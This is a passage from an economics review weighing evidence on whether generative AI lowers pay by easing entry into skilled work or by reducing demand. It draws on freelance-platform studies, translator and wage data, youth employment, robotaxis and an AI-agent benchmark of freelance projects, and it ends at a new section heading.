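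3. They measured how much each kind of information raised or lowered a freelancer's predicted contracts compared with the average. The answer depends on what else the model already knows, so they ran it with all 16 combinations of the four and averaged the results.
4. They used difference-in-differences to see whether these contributions changed more after ChatGPT in types of work with higher AI exposure.

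The table compares the most exposed type of work, translation, with work that has no exposure.

| | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-presentation, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Most of the 7.8 per cent fall in the second row would have appeared even if clients still cared as much about skill. The four contributions add up to a freelancer's predicted contracts, so when contracts fall by 7 per cent, the contributions together must fall by about as much. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this. A profile also shows what kind of work a person does. If clients simply needed fewer translators, a translator's profile would predict fewer contracts, even if clients choosing between translators cared about skill as much as before. The rise in the contribution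 of price is more informative, because the contributions fell overall.

Siddiq and Zhang therefore ran two tests that were more direct. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles won more contracts than those with weak ones. That gap narrowed by 6.2 per cent more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by 10.3 per cent more in the final year. Higher-priced freelancers had also won more contracts than cheaper ones. In the final year, this second gap narrowed by 7.9 per cent more in the most exposed work. It should have widened if clients had begun to treat a high price as a sign of quality.

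UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes the last result as a 7.9 per cent increase in contracts for cheaper freelancers. But the gap between cheaper and more expensive freelancers could have narrowed even if both lost work, as long as the expensive ones lost more.

These results could plausibly be due to chance too. Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 types of work and repeated the analysis 2,000 times. For the final year, 17 per cent of shuffles changed the strong-profile gap by at least as much as the real scores did, and 12 per cent did so for the price gap. For the whole period, the figures were 35 and 41 per cent. Each result alone is weak evidence, but the two final-year results together are stronger, because both gaps narrowed by as much as they really did in only 0.5 per cent of shuffles.

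Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only once, in March 2026, so they don't know what clients read in 2021. They also saw each freelancer's advertised rate only once, so they can't tell whether anyone cut their price. The advertised rates are still a fair guide to who was expensive before ChatGPT, because they were closely related to the rates clients actually paid then. The data exclude freelancers who closed their accounts and everyone who joined after 2022, so the study misses most of the newcomers who might have used AI to enter a trade.

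The exposure scores also look dated. They measure the share of tasks that a language model alone could speed up by at least half, and they give translation 0.8, software development 0.05 and graphic design zero. By 2026, AI was writing a lot of software and producing a lot of images, so it had also affected some of the freelancers counted as unexposed. This probably makes the measured differences too small.

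The results fit commoditisation but don't establish it, and they concern who gets hired, not what anyone earns.

### Freelancers who moved into programming

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers more direct evidence of easier entry because its data record who bid for which jobs. The data cover 1.6 million jobs on another large freelance website from September 2021 to August 2023. The researchers grouped the jobs into 1,082 small markets by the skills clients asked for, then compared the 917 markets most related to language models' capabilities with the rest.

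In the more exposed markets, the number of jobs fell by 20 per cent relative to the less exposed ones, and the number of bids fell by 15 per cent. The average number of bids per job rose by 15 per cent, and the total value of completed contracts fell by 27 per cent.

Programming differed from the other exposed work. The figures below are in log points, again relative to less exposed markets.

| | Exposed programming work | Other exposed work |
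|---|---|---|
| Jobs posted | −20 | −24 |
| Bids | −9 | −24 |
| Average bids per job | +20 | +8 |

Demand fell by similar amounts in programming and in other exposed work, but bids held up much better in programming. The first two rows allow a rough separation of lost demand from new competition. A programmer who kept bidding as often as before would have won about 11 per cent fewer jobs. If bids for programming had fallen as fast as bids for other exposed work, that programmer would have won slightly more jobs than before, because enough rivals would have left to make up for the missing jobs. Outside programming, freelancers left about as fast as the jobs did, so lost demand explains nearly all of the decline. The bottom row, which averages across markets differently, also shows competition growing most in programming.

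More bids don't necessarily mean more bidders, because ChatGPT makes bids easier to write. But freelancers could use it to write bids for any kind of work, so easier bid-writing does little to explain the difference between programming and other work.

The extra bids came mainly from people who were already on the website. The number of new sign-ups changed no more in programming than in other exposed work. Existing freelancers had good reason to switch to programming, since those jobs paid $345 on average and other jobs paid $239. Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 freelancers who had bid both before and after ChatGPT, and measured the share of the work they bid for that involved programming. The more a freelancer had relied on exposed work, the more they shifted towards programming. The programming share rose by 7 percentage points among freelancers with a perfect rating and by 1.4 points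 among everyone else. It rose by 11 points among those who had earned money on the site before ChatGPT, and fell slightly among those who had not.

So the people who moved into programming were mostly the more successful freelancers. ChatGPT could write code for anyone, but a newcomer still had to win the job, understand what the client wanted and notice when the code failed. Experienced freelancers could already do some of that. This fits Hosseini and Lichtinger's assumption that people mostly enter occupations close to their own.

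It is less clear how many of them were new to programming. Programming already made up 36 per cent, on average, of the work that freelancers with perfect ratings were bidding for, so some could have been programmers who gave up their writing jobs rather than writers who learned to program with AI. But scripting languages are usually easier to learn, and their markets held up better than those for other languages, which suggests that at least some of the freelancers were beginners.

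Freelancers who moved earned 12 per cent more per bid, while those who kept relying on exposed work lost 21 per cent of their monthly earnings. These figures probably overstate the benefit of moving, because those who moved were already more successful. The data also end in August 2023, and AI systems can now do far more of a programming job. This helps complete beginners, but it also helps clients who would rather not hire anyone.

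### Top freelancers lost work too

A strong reputation did not protect freelance writers. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers who wrote, edited or proofread with those in less affected work, using data up to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the writers and editors got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less. The effects were almost identical for designers and illustrators after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

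The 2 per cent figure is probably far too low. Most freelancers got no work at all in a typical month, and the formula that Hui and colleagues used to include those months doesn't give a true percentage when there are so many zeros. They also estimated separately that the chance of getting any job in a month fell by about 10 per cent, and that freelancers who did get work had 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. Together, that means about 14 per cent fewer jobs, which is closer to the fall that Liu and colleagues found. Siddiq and Zhang's 7 per cent may also be too low, because their freelancers won no contracts in more than half of all quarters.

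Hui and colleagues measured freelancers' quality in several ways, including past earnings, ratings and hourly rate. Ranking high on these measures did not protect freelancers, and by some measures the best lost more than the rest, although many of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers call this evidence "suggestive". In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a later Brookings summary for general readers, they state more firmly that top freelancers lost more, and suggest that weaker freelancers could now produce nearly the same quality for less.

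That explanation fits the idea that AI made it easier to enter the market, but the paper gives others. Top freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much after AI arrived, so a client who switched to ChatGPT would save most by dropping one of them. They may also have been doing different kinds of jobs from other freelancers, ones that AI could do well. Hui and colleagues had no data on job advertisements or on who used AI, and they say they can't separate changes in demand from changes in supply.

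Top writers lost jobs, while highly rated freelancers moved into programming. A good reputation seems to have helped freelancers switch to a different kind of work more than it helped them keep the work they had. This reading is tentative because the two studies cover different websites and measure success differently.

### What happened to translators

Translators were losing work to machines long before ChatGPT. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. In areas where use of Google Translate grew one percentage point faster, translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points more slowly. They estimate that the country would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs over the period without machine translation.

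Easier entry alone should have increased the number of translators and lowered their pay, as happened with taxi drivers. Slower job growth points to lost demand instead. But official employment figures could miss some newcomers, such as bilingual people who correct machine translations as a sideline.

Demand has also shifted from translation to post-editing. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that clients pay less for post-editing because they see it as simple work that almost anyone can do, even though finding a mistake in a fluent sentence can be harder than translating the sentence. The paper is a position statement that draws on other studies and on interviews with freelancers, so it is better evidence of how clients set rates than of how far pay has fallen. Rajpal also cites an experiment in which people chose to pay workers less for using AI even when the results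 were equally good.

A lower rate per word doesn't necessarily mean lower pay per day. The next table uses invented figures for a client who needs 100,000 words translated.

| | Rate per word | Words per day | Pay per day | Days of work | Client pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 10 cents | 2,500 | $250 | 40 | $10,000 |
| Correcting machine output | 6 cents | 5,000 | $300 | 20 | $6,000 |
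| The same, after newcomers lower the rate | 4 cents | 5,000 | $200 | 20 | $4,000 |

In the second row, a translator earns more per day than before, but there is only half as much work, so translators as a group lose $4,000 before any newcomers arrive. The client would need twice as many words translated to keep them all busy, which would take an elasticity of demand of about 1.4. In the third row, people with less training start offering to correct the drafts. Translators lose another $2,000 to lower rates and have to share the remaining 20 days of work with the newcomers.

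Translators' earnings depend as much on how fast they can correct a draft as on the rate. At 6 cents a word, a translator has to correct about 4,170 words a day to earn the original $250. A translator who needs to check every sentence against the source and manages only 3,500 words earns $210. A newcomer who reads only the machine translation can work faster and accept a lower rate, and a client who doesn't know both languages may not notice the errors the newcomer missed.

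Evidence on actual earnings is mixed. In a survey that Britain's Society of Authors published in 2024, 36 per cent of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43 per cent said it had reduced their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay for American interpreters and translators with an employer rose 11 per cent, from $53,640 in May 2022 to $59,440 in May 2024, while consumer prices rose about 7 per cent. But the pay figures exclude the self-employed, who are most exposed to falling rates, and include interpreters, many of whom work in courts and hospitals, where a mistake can do serious harm.

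Lost demand is therefore the better-documented part of translators' losses. To measure the effect of newcomers, researchers would need to follow the same translators' rates for the same kind of work over several years, and record who now does the jobs they lost. Siddiq and Zhang's data can't show this because they include only one advertised rate per freelancer and nobody who joined after 2022.

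## Do wages across whole economies show AI opening up skilled work?

A freelancer's rates can fall within weeks, but most workers are employees whose salaries change slowly. If AI is opening up skilled work on a large scale, the effect should eventually reach them too and appear in payroll records, household surveys and job advertisements.

### What to look for

Easier entry should lower pay in an occupation while employment holds steady or rises. Direct automation should reduce employment, and usually pay as well. Economists can measure changes in pay and jobs more easily than shifts in supply and demand, but rearranging the earlier formulas gives one from the other:

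rise in supply = change in jobs − n × change in pay

change in demand = change in jobs + e × change in pay

As before, n and e are the elasticities of supply and demand for labour. Suppose pay falls by 6 log points and the number of jobs stays the same. If both elasticities are 1, supply rose by 6 log points and demand fell by 6, so easier entry and automation each caused half of the fall in pay. But people who have trained for years are slow to leave an occupation, so n may be close to zero. If it is zero, supply did not rise and the fall in demand caused the whole fall in pay. Lower pay with steady employment is therefore weaker evidence of easier entry than it looks, particularly in the first few years.

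Employers also avoid cutting salaries. When they need less labour, many stop hiring instead, so automation may leave fewer jobs for young people before it lowers anyone's pay. The clearest sign that skilled work has become easier to enter would be a growing number of people doing it without the usual training.

### Advertised jobs and advertised pay

Klein Teeselink and Carey studied hundreds of millions of job advertisements posted in 39 countries before and after ChatGPT's release. Advertisements fell by an average of 6.1 per cent in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). The fall was larger in countries that make it hard to dismiss people, probably because employers there hesitate to hire someone they might not need in a few years.

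Fewer job advertisements don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because employers also advertise to replace people who leave. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that since language models arrived, job-switching has declined more among American workers highly exposed to AI than among others. When fewer people switch jobs, employers have fewer vacancies to advertise.

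Pay depended on which tasks AI could do, as Autor and Thompson's model predicts. King's College London reports that pay rises when AI takes over the simpler tasks, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and falls when AI can do the specialised ones, as with junior software engineers. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the same results more cautiously, saying that advertised pay rose in the first case and did not rise in the second. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* calls the rise slight.

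In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink himself says the evidence is early. He describes a comparison between jobs with the same number of exposed tasks, in which pay grew more where those tasks were inexpert. The comparison is only relative, so pay may not have fallen where the tasks were expert. It is still the best economy-wide test of the theory so far, because a general slump in office work would have affected both kinds of job. But it tests only half of what easier entry predicts, because job advertisements show the pay offered to new recruits, not whether less trained people got the jobs or what happened to the people already in them.

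In Beijing, advertised pay seems to have fallen outright. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorted 5 million job advertisements by neighbourhood and scored each neighbourhood on how exposed its jobs were to AI in 2018. After ChatGPT's release, neighbourhoods that were one standard deviation more exposed offered about 14 per cent less pay than they otherwise would have. The estimated loss was 17.5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024, though the 2024 figure could be due to chance.

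He and colleagues give two reasons for the fall in pay: AI made skilled work easier, and too many skilled people were competing for it. In exposed neighbourhoods, the share of advertised jobs that required high skills rose while pay for those jobs dropped. They interpret the rising share as a growing supply of skilled workers, but job advertisements show what employers want, not how many people can do the work. They also tested whether pay fell most after ChatGPT's release where jobs required more education or where competition was strongest. Both results were in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant.

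The timing is a bigger problem. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, as China was tightening regulation of its technology companies. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, and the leading Chinese chatbots opened to the public only at the end of August 2023. A loss of 17.5 per cent in 2023 looks too large and too early for AI to be the main cause. He and colleagues controlled for the technology crackdown only through the share of each neighbourhood's advertisements that came from the software industry.

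### Is schooling worth less?

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, ask whether AI has changed what schooling and experience are worth. They reason that schools mostly teach knowledge that can be written down, which AI now supplies cheaply, while practice teaches judgement that is harder to separate from the person who has it. Using an official American survey of hourly pay from 2018 to June 2026, they compared the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, such as software developers, lawyers and financial managers, with the least exposed quarter, such as waiters, truck drivers and construction labourers.

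Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling went with 7.5 log points more pay in the exposed occupations. Afterwards this return fell by 0.55 log points (standard error 0.19) relative to the unexposed occupations, where the return stayed at 1.7 log points. The return to an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into their careers, did not clearly change at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 at twenty-five.

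These figures all describe pay gaps, which can narrow whether pay is rising or falling. In the invented example below, two people do the same exposed job, one with 12 years of schooling and one with 16. In each of the last three rows, the return to schooling falls from 7.5 to 6.95 log points per year of schooling.

| | 12 years of schooling | 16 years of schooling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | $20.00 | $27.00 | 35% |
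| After, if only the graduate loses | $20.00 | $26.41 | 32% |
| After, if only the other worker gains | $20.45 | $27.00 | 32% |
| After, if both gain | $22.00 | $29.05 | 32% |

Levy Yeyati and colleagues separately estimate any change in the general level of pay. They find that a graduate with fifteen years' experience in an exposed occupation earned 3.2 log points less than expected, and that people with less schooling lost less. This estimate is less reliable than the one for the change in the gap, because it assumes that without AI, lawyers' pay would have grown in step with waiters' pay, but low-paid Americans got unusually large rises after the pandemic.

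The lower return to schooling fits with easier entry, but the result for experience fits less well. If AI let beginners work like veterans, the return to the first years of experience should have fallen. Instead it rose. Added up over ten years of experience, the changes amount to a wage gain of about 2 log points relative to a complete beginner. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI makes practical judgement more valuable by supplying the book knowledge that goes with it, and that some of what older workers know is tied to methods AI has made obsolete.

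In the exposed occupations, the share of workers with a college degree rose by 0.8 percentage points relative to the unexposed occupations, continuing an earlier trend, and the share under thirty fell by 1.4 points. So schooling appears to have lost some of its value without any visible influx of less educated workers.

The result depends on how researchers treat the highest earners. To protect privacy, the survey hides exact pay above a limit, which affects 11.5 per cent of responses in exposed occupations and 0.7 per cent in unexposed ones. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Census Bureau began replacing the hidden figures with an average for top earners, which is higher than the old cap. If researchers treat these averages as actual pay, the fall in the return to schooling shrinks from 0.55 to 0.09 log points. Levy Yeyati and colleagues instead treat the hidden figures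 as unknown amounts above the limit, and when they apply the old cap to every year, the fall is 0.53, close to 0.55. They cite Absawy (2026), which used the same survey and reported a rising education premium.

Their method seems the better one, but two of their own checks raise doubts about whether AI caused the drop. The drop was largest, at 0.91 log points, in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when AI was much less capable and fewer people used it at work. A comparison between two groups of occupations that both have low exposure to AI produced a drop of similar size. In that comparison, unlike the main one, the gap had already been closing before ChatGPT, but the result still shows that forces other than AI can produce a change this big.

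### Who is losing pay?

If AI is lowering wages by making skilled work easier to enter, experts should lose most, because scarcity adds most to their pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found the reverse. They compared pay in 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Claude to identify the occupations exposed to AI. After 2023, pay in exposed occupations fell by 6.7 per cent relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. The relative loss was 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3 per cent among service workers, while top earners had no significant loss.

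A fall in demand for workers who can't easily move to other work would explain lower pay with steady employment better than easier entry would. Easier entry also predicts that pattern, but low-paid service workers have little expertise for AI to make less scarce. When n is close to zero, a fall in demand lowers pay without changing the number of jobs.

The study's findings are also fragile because only 11 occupations count as highly exposed, according to Axios. That is fewer than three, on average, in each quarter of the pay range, so the 24.3 per cent figure may rest on one or two occupations. Apollo, an investment firm, published the paper, and its summary is loosely worded. Edlich and Slok describe a 6.7 per cent decline in wage growth, but Axios reports that growth was 6.7 percentage points lower. Edlich and Slok estimate a total loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers,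 or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7 per cent of a $72,000 salary, so they probably mean that pay ended up 6.7 per cent lower than it would have been.

Results from Britain look more like the loss of an expert premium. Klein Teeselink told Singh that hiring, salaries and junior employment had fallen in the more exposed firms and occupations, and that the falls were concentrated in high-wage work. He doesn't think this proves that AI has replaced anyone. Firms may be putting off hiring because they don't know how many people they will need.

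In Germany, experts gained from AI. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025), a study from the research institute RWI, used administrative records to follow individual workers from 2017 to 2023, which avoids the problem that newcomers can pull down an occupation's average. It measured AI's local presence by the share of job advertisements in a worker's area and occupation that asked for AI skills. Doubling that share had no clear effect on the average worker, but it raised earnings in the most complex jobs by 0.65 per cent, or about €403 a year, and lowered them by up to 0.3 per cent in simpler ones. The lowest-paid tenth of workers earned 3.9 per cent less and worked eight fewer days a year, while the highest-paid earned 2.5 per cent more.

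Storm and colleagues conclude that their findings cast doubt on the hope that AI will reduce inequality. But the study is a weak test of whether AI makes skilled work easier to enter. Most of the period it covers came before generative AI, and firms that advertise for AI skills often want someone to build or run AI systems, which needn't make an expert's work easier for a beginner. There is a hint of the opposite effect in the occupations that do the most analytic work, such as software development, where experts gained only about a third as much as experts in other fields.

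Some studies find no loss of pay. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, report that exposure to AI predicts slightly higher wages. This doesn't establish that AI raised pay, because people in well-paid jobs are more likely to encounter AI at work. Stronger evidence comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, linked surveys of chatbot use to official earnings records and ruled out average effects on earnings larger than 1 per cent in either direction. Ahn and Carollo found that AI was associated with faster wage growth in the United States, but this advantage shrank markedly after language models arrived.

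Daron Acemoglu doubted early on that AI would narrow pay gaps. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he showed that AI can make low-skilled workers better at some tasks and still increase inequality, and he found no evidence that it would make earnings more equal. The German and Apollo results support him. In both, the largest losses are at the bottom. Easier entry into skilled work should do the least harm there, and might even raise pay as people move up into the jobs that have opened.

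### Fewer jobs for young workers

Pay can fall in both Autor and Thompson's account of junior programmers and Ide and Talamàs's, but the two accounts differ on whether more or fewer people will do the work. So far, the number of young people in exposed jobs has gone down. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses American payroll records to compare the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 15 log points, or about 14 per cent, relative to the least exposed. The changes for older workers were much smaller and could be due to chance. Pay changed less than employment.

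If skilled work had become easier to enter, more young people would have been hired. Instead, fewer of them have jobs, while pay is roughly the same. It seems more likely that employers need less junior work and have stopped recruiting for it. Something other than AI could also be the cause.

The main rival explanation is interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and took them from near zero to more than 5 per cent by July 2023. Higher rates hurt firms that borrow now to earn money years later, and many of those are technology companies that employ a lot of workers exposed to AI. Firms under pressure often cut hiring first, which hurts young people. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026), Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that broad economic forces like this, rather than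 AI, may explain the fall in entry-level hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained the difference by comparing exposed and unexposed young workers at the same firm at the same time. A difference of 15 log points remained. A rise in interest rates that made a firm cut back everywhere could not produce this difference, because it would affect both groups. But the comparison doesn't rule out that higher rates affected the groups differently, since a firm short of credit might cancel its new software projects and keep its warehouse staff.

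The timing of the change doesn't show whether AI or interest rates caused it, either. Wang and colleagues analysed 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, and found that firms began shifting hiring away from exposed jobs after the third quarter of 2023. Companies were then starting to buy business versions of AI tools, but interest rates had also just peaked. The evidence on schooling slightly favours AI as the explanation, because the return to schooling in exposed occupations had not changed by October 2022, after seven months of rising interest rates.

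Remote work is another possible cause of the decline in entry-level jobs. It makes junior staff more expensive to train, and it spread shortly before generative AI did. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* cites Lambert and Schindler's study of job advertisements and new hires in four English-speaking countries, which found that remote work explained the decline better than AI did. The two causes are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home also tend to be jobs that AI can do (the correlation is 0.7). Comparing workers within one firm doesn't help much, because some of them, such as programmers, can work from home while others, such as warehouse staff, can't.

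Not every study finds a decline. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) conclude that AI has not affected the youth labor market in Finland. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes research by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs on nearly 22,000 firms. Firms in the top third for AI spending increased their staff by 10.2 per cent in the two years after they started paying for AI, mostly in entry-level roles. But they spent only about $33 per employee a month, which seems too little to have caused so much growth. More likely, firms that were already expanding bought more software.

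### Why exposure predicts so little

Most of these studies sort occupations by exposure and compare averages, which can hide opposite changes within the exposed group. In Autor and Thompson's example, computers took over routine tasks from both kinds of clerk, but pay rose for one and fell for the other. A study that averaged the two might have found no effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger's estimates suggest the same problem with AI, since occupations with almost identical exposure differ widely in how many more people AI would qualify to do them. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* also calls exposure alone "too blunt a measure" to predict which jobs face disruption soon.

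The choice of score can also change the results, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues switched to a score based on how much time a language model could save, the fall in the return to schooling was similar, at 0.42 log points, but the rise in the return to early experience was much weaker.

The tasks in a job also change, while most exposure scores stay fixed. Wang and colleagues instead scored each advertisement by the tasks it listed. The average exposure of advertised jobs rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, about 52 per cent of the decline came from firms advertising fewer exposed jobs, and 39 per cent from firms rewriting the tasks in jobs they continued to advertise. A fixed score for each occupation would not reflect employers removing exposed tasks from a job.

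### Easier entry or lost demand?

Weaker demand for new recruits fits the combined evidence slightly better than easier entry into skilled work does. It can explain why exposed jobs have fewer advertisements and fewer young workers, and why the low-paid lost most in the American and German studies. It also doesn't require an influx of less trained people, and the American survey doesn't show one. The closest evidence of such an influx comes from Brazil, where de Souza, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, found that AI in production settings increased the employment of low-skilled and young workers.

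Two results suggest that AI made skilled work easier to enter. Pay lagged in jobs where AI could do the expert tasks, and the return to schooling fell somewhat in occupations exposed to AI. Lower demand for workers would not easily explain the first result by itself, unless employers also cut back more on those jobs. But in the models of Agrawal and colleagues and of Fukui and colleagues, skill can lose value before any newcomers arrive, so the return to schooling could fall while the same people stay in the same jobs.

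The evidence favors lost demand only weakly, because interest rates, remote work or caution could explain much of the fall in hiring. The absence of newcomers is also weak evidence against easier entry in the longer run, because people need years to retrain and change occupations even with AI's help, and the most recent pay data here end three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

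## Does easier entry last, or does full automation follow?

Newcomers to cotton weaving had about a generation before the power loom began to replace them. Ride-hailing drivers had roughly a decade before driverless taxis took a noticeable share of their trips. People who now use AI to take up programming or design may have less time, because the same systems are getting better at doing the whole job.

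### Four steps from helping experts to replacing everyone

At first a tool helps people who already have the skill. Navigation units helped taxi drivers avoid some wrong turns years before Uber existed. Experts get more done and stay just as scarce, so their pay rises if demand is elastic.

Then the tool becomes good enough for a novice to do the job. Navigation and ride-hailing apps together did this for driving in the 2010s, and Abraham and colleagues found that the number of people entering the trade rose dramatically in that period. Employment grows, but existing workers lose the raise they had gained from the tool, and perhaps more.

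Next, customers find that they can use the tool without hiring anyone. A shop owner who used to pay a freelancer for product descriptions asks a chatbot for them instead. Pay and employment both fall, because customers no longer need a novice who uses the same tool to do the work cheaply.

Finally, the system does the work without being prompted, and people keep only the work it can't do. For example, it might detect that new stock has arrived, then write and publish the descriptions.

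The table continues the earlier example of 100 workers who earn $20 an hour, with a demand elasticity of 2 and a supply elasticity of 1. The tool first raises productivity by 30 log points, then adds 30 log points to the supply of workers. Customers later start doing half of the paid work themselves, and the machine does nine tenths of what remains. Nobody will do the job for less than the $14 an hour they could earn elsewhere.

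| | Hourly pay | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | $20.00 | 100 |
| The tool helps experts | $22.10 | 111 |
| Novices can do the job | $20.00 | 135 |
| Customers do half of it themselves | $15.87 | 107 |
| The machine does most of the rest unprompted | $14.00 | 14 |

Once customers are doing half of the work themselves, the occupation still has more jobs than before the technology arrived, although pay has fallen by a fifth. Comparing the number of jobs with the original number would therefore show growth, even though the occupation had already begun to shrink.

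Newcomers can gain even if the work doesn't last. While entry is easy, they earn $6 an hour more than they could elsewhere, so someone who spent $3,000 learning the job recovers it in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. People who borrow to buy equipment, such as a car, and expect years of work to repay the loan face a greater risk.

The steps from easier entry to full automation can overlap or arrive together. Driverless taxis let passengers stop hiring a driver without learning to do the job themselves, and at the same time automated all of the driving, though a passenger still has to request the ride.

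### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The data firm YipitData estimates that driverless taxis account for 15 per cent of the value of ride-hailing orders in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16 per cent in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*).

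Waymo is not yet a cheap substitute for a human driver. Nearly half of the miles its cars drive in California carry no passenger. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* gives average Bay Area fares of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, though the gap had been narrowing. For now, drivers are more likely to lose passengers because some people prefer a driverless car than because Waymo undercuts them on price.

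The evidence on drivers' pay is mixed. Gridwise (2026), a company that tracks ride-hailing drivers' earnings, compared Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with the rest of the country. By the end of 2025, trips per hour had fallen by 5.3 per cent in these five cities and by 2.6 per cent nationwide.

Yet drivers in San Francisco earned 16 per cent more per quarter in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. Much of the increase seems to have come from the apps taking less. The median passenger fare stayed at $16.95, while the median fee the apps kept fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Leaving aside taxes and insurance, that would raise the driver's part of the fare by 11 per cent, from $13.85 to $15.31. The apps can raise drivers' pay this way by at most another $1.64 a trip.

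Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports from Gridwise data that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The apps' percentage fee fell by only 3 per cent there, compared with 46 per cent in San Francisco. The contrast suggests that drivers' losses depend partly on whether the apps absorb them, much as medallion owners may have absorbed some of New York taxi drivers' losses to Uber. But two cities are limited evidence, and Gridwise warns that it can't separate the effect of driverless cars from everything else that changed. Drivers in Atlanta also blame Waymo for lower incomes, but their union has only anecdotes and screenshots as evidence and concedes that fuel and insurance costs could have contributed, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

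The clearest estimate of a loss comes from Wuhan, in China, where Baidu runs a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go. In a difference-in-differences study of more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' income, Yu and colleagues found that the service cut average daily income by 10.9 per cent. Drivers also reported working longer hours, so their hourly loss was probably larger. The figure is close to the 10 per cent that Berger and colleagues found for Uber, but in Wuhan the likely cause is lower demand for drivers rather than more people becoming drivers.

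People may stop entering a trade before it is automated. Salman (2025) found that truck-driving employment and the number of people getting commercial driving licences fell more in parts of the United States that were more exposed to driverless vehicles. Having fewer entrants should support the pay of the drivers who stay, but those drivers also worked longer hours, which offsets some of the shortage.

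### How much freelance work can AI finish alone?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a customer could use AI instead of hiring a freelancer. It uses 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed them, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. Each project includes written instructions, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

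An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional, and human evaluators compare their work. The index is the percentage of projects in which the AI's work fulfills the instructions at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Partly finished projects get no credit.

The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the best score had reached 41.3 per cent by November 2026, compared with 17.9 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2's predecessor and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

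This doesn't mean AI can take 41 per cent of freelancers' income. The index counts every project equally, and the average project cost $633, more than three times the median, so a few expensive ones account for much of the money. Mazeika and colleagues also left out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The instructions came from the professional who had done the job, so they contained everything the agent needed, whereas a real client may not know what to ask for.

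Still, a higher success rate can change clients' behaviour abruptly. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, and trying AI first costs $10 in fees and $30 worth of the client's time to check the result. Trying AI first is then worthwhile if it succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, it saves an average of $5 in freelancer fees. At 41.3 per cent, it saves $83, and if every client tried it, freelancers would lose about four in ten of these jobs. Clients who can't judge the result would have less reason to try.

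### Firms that stopped buying freelance work

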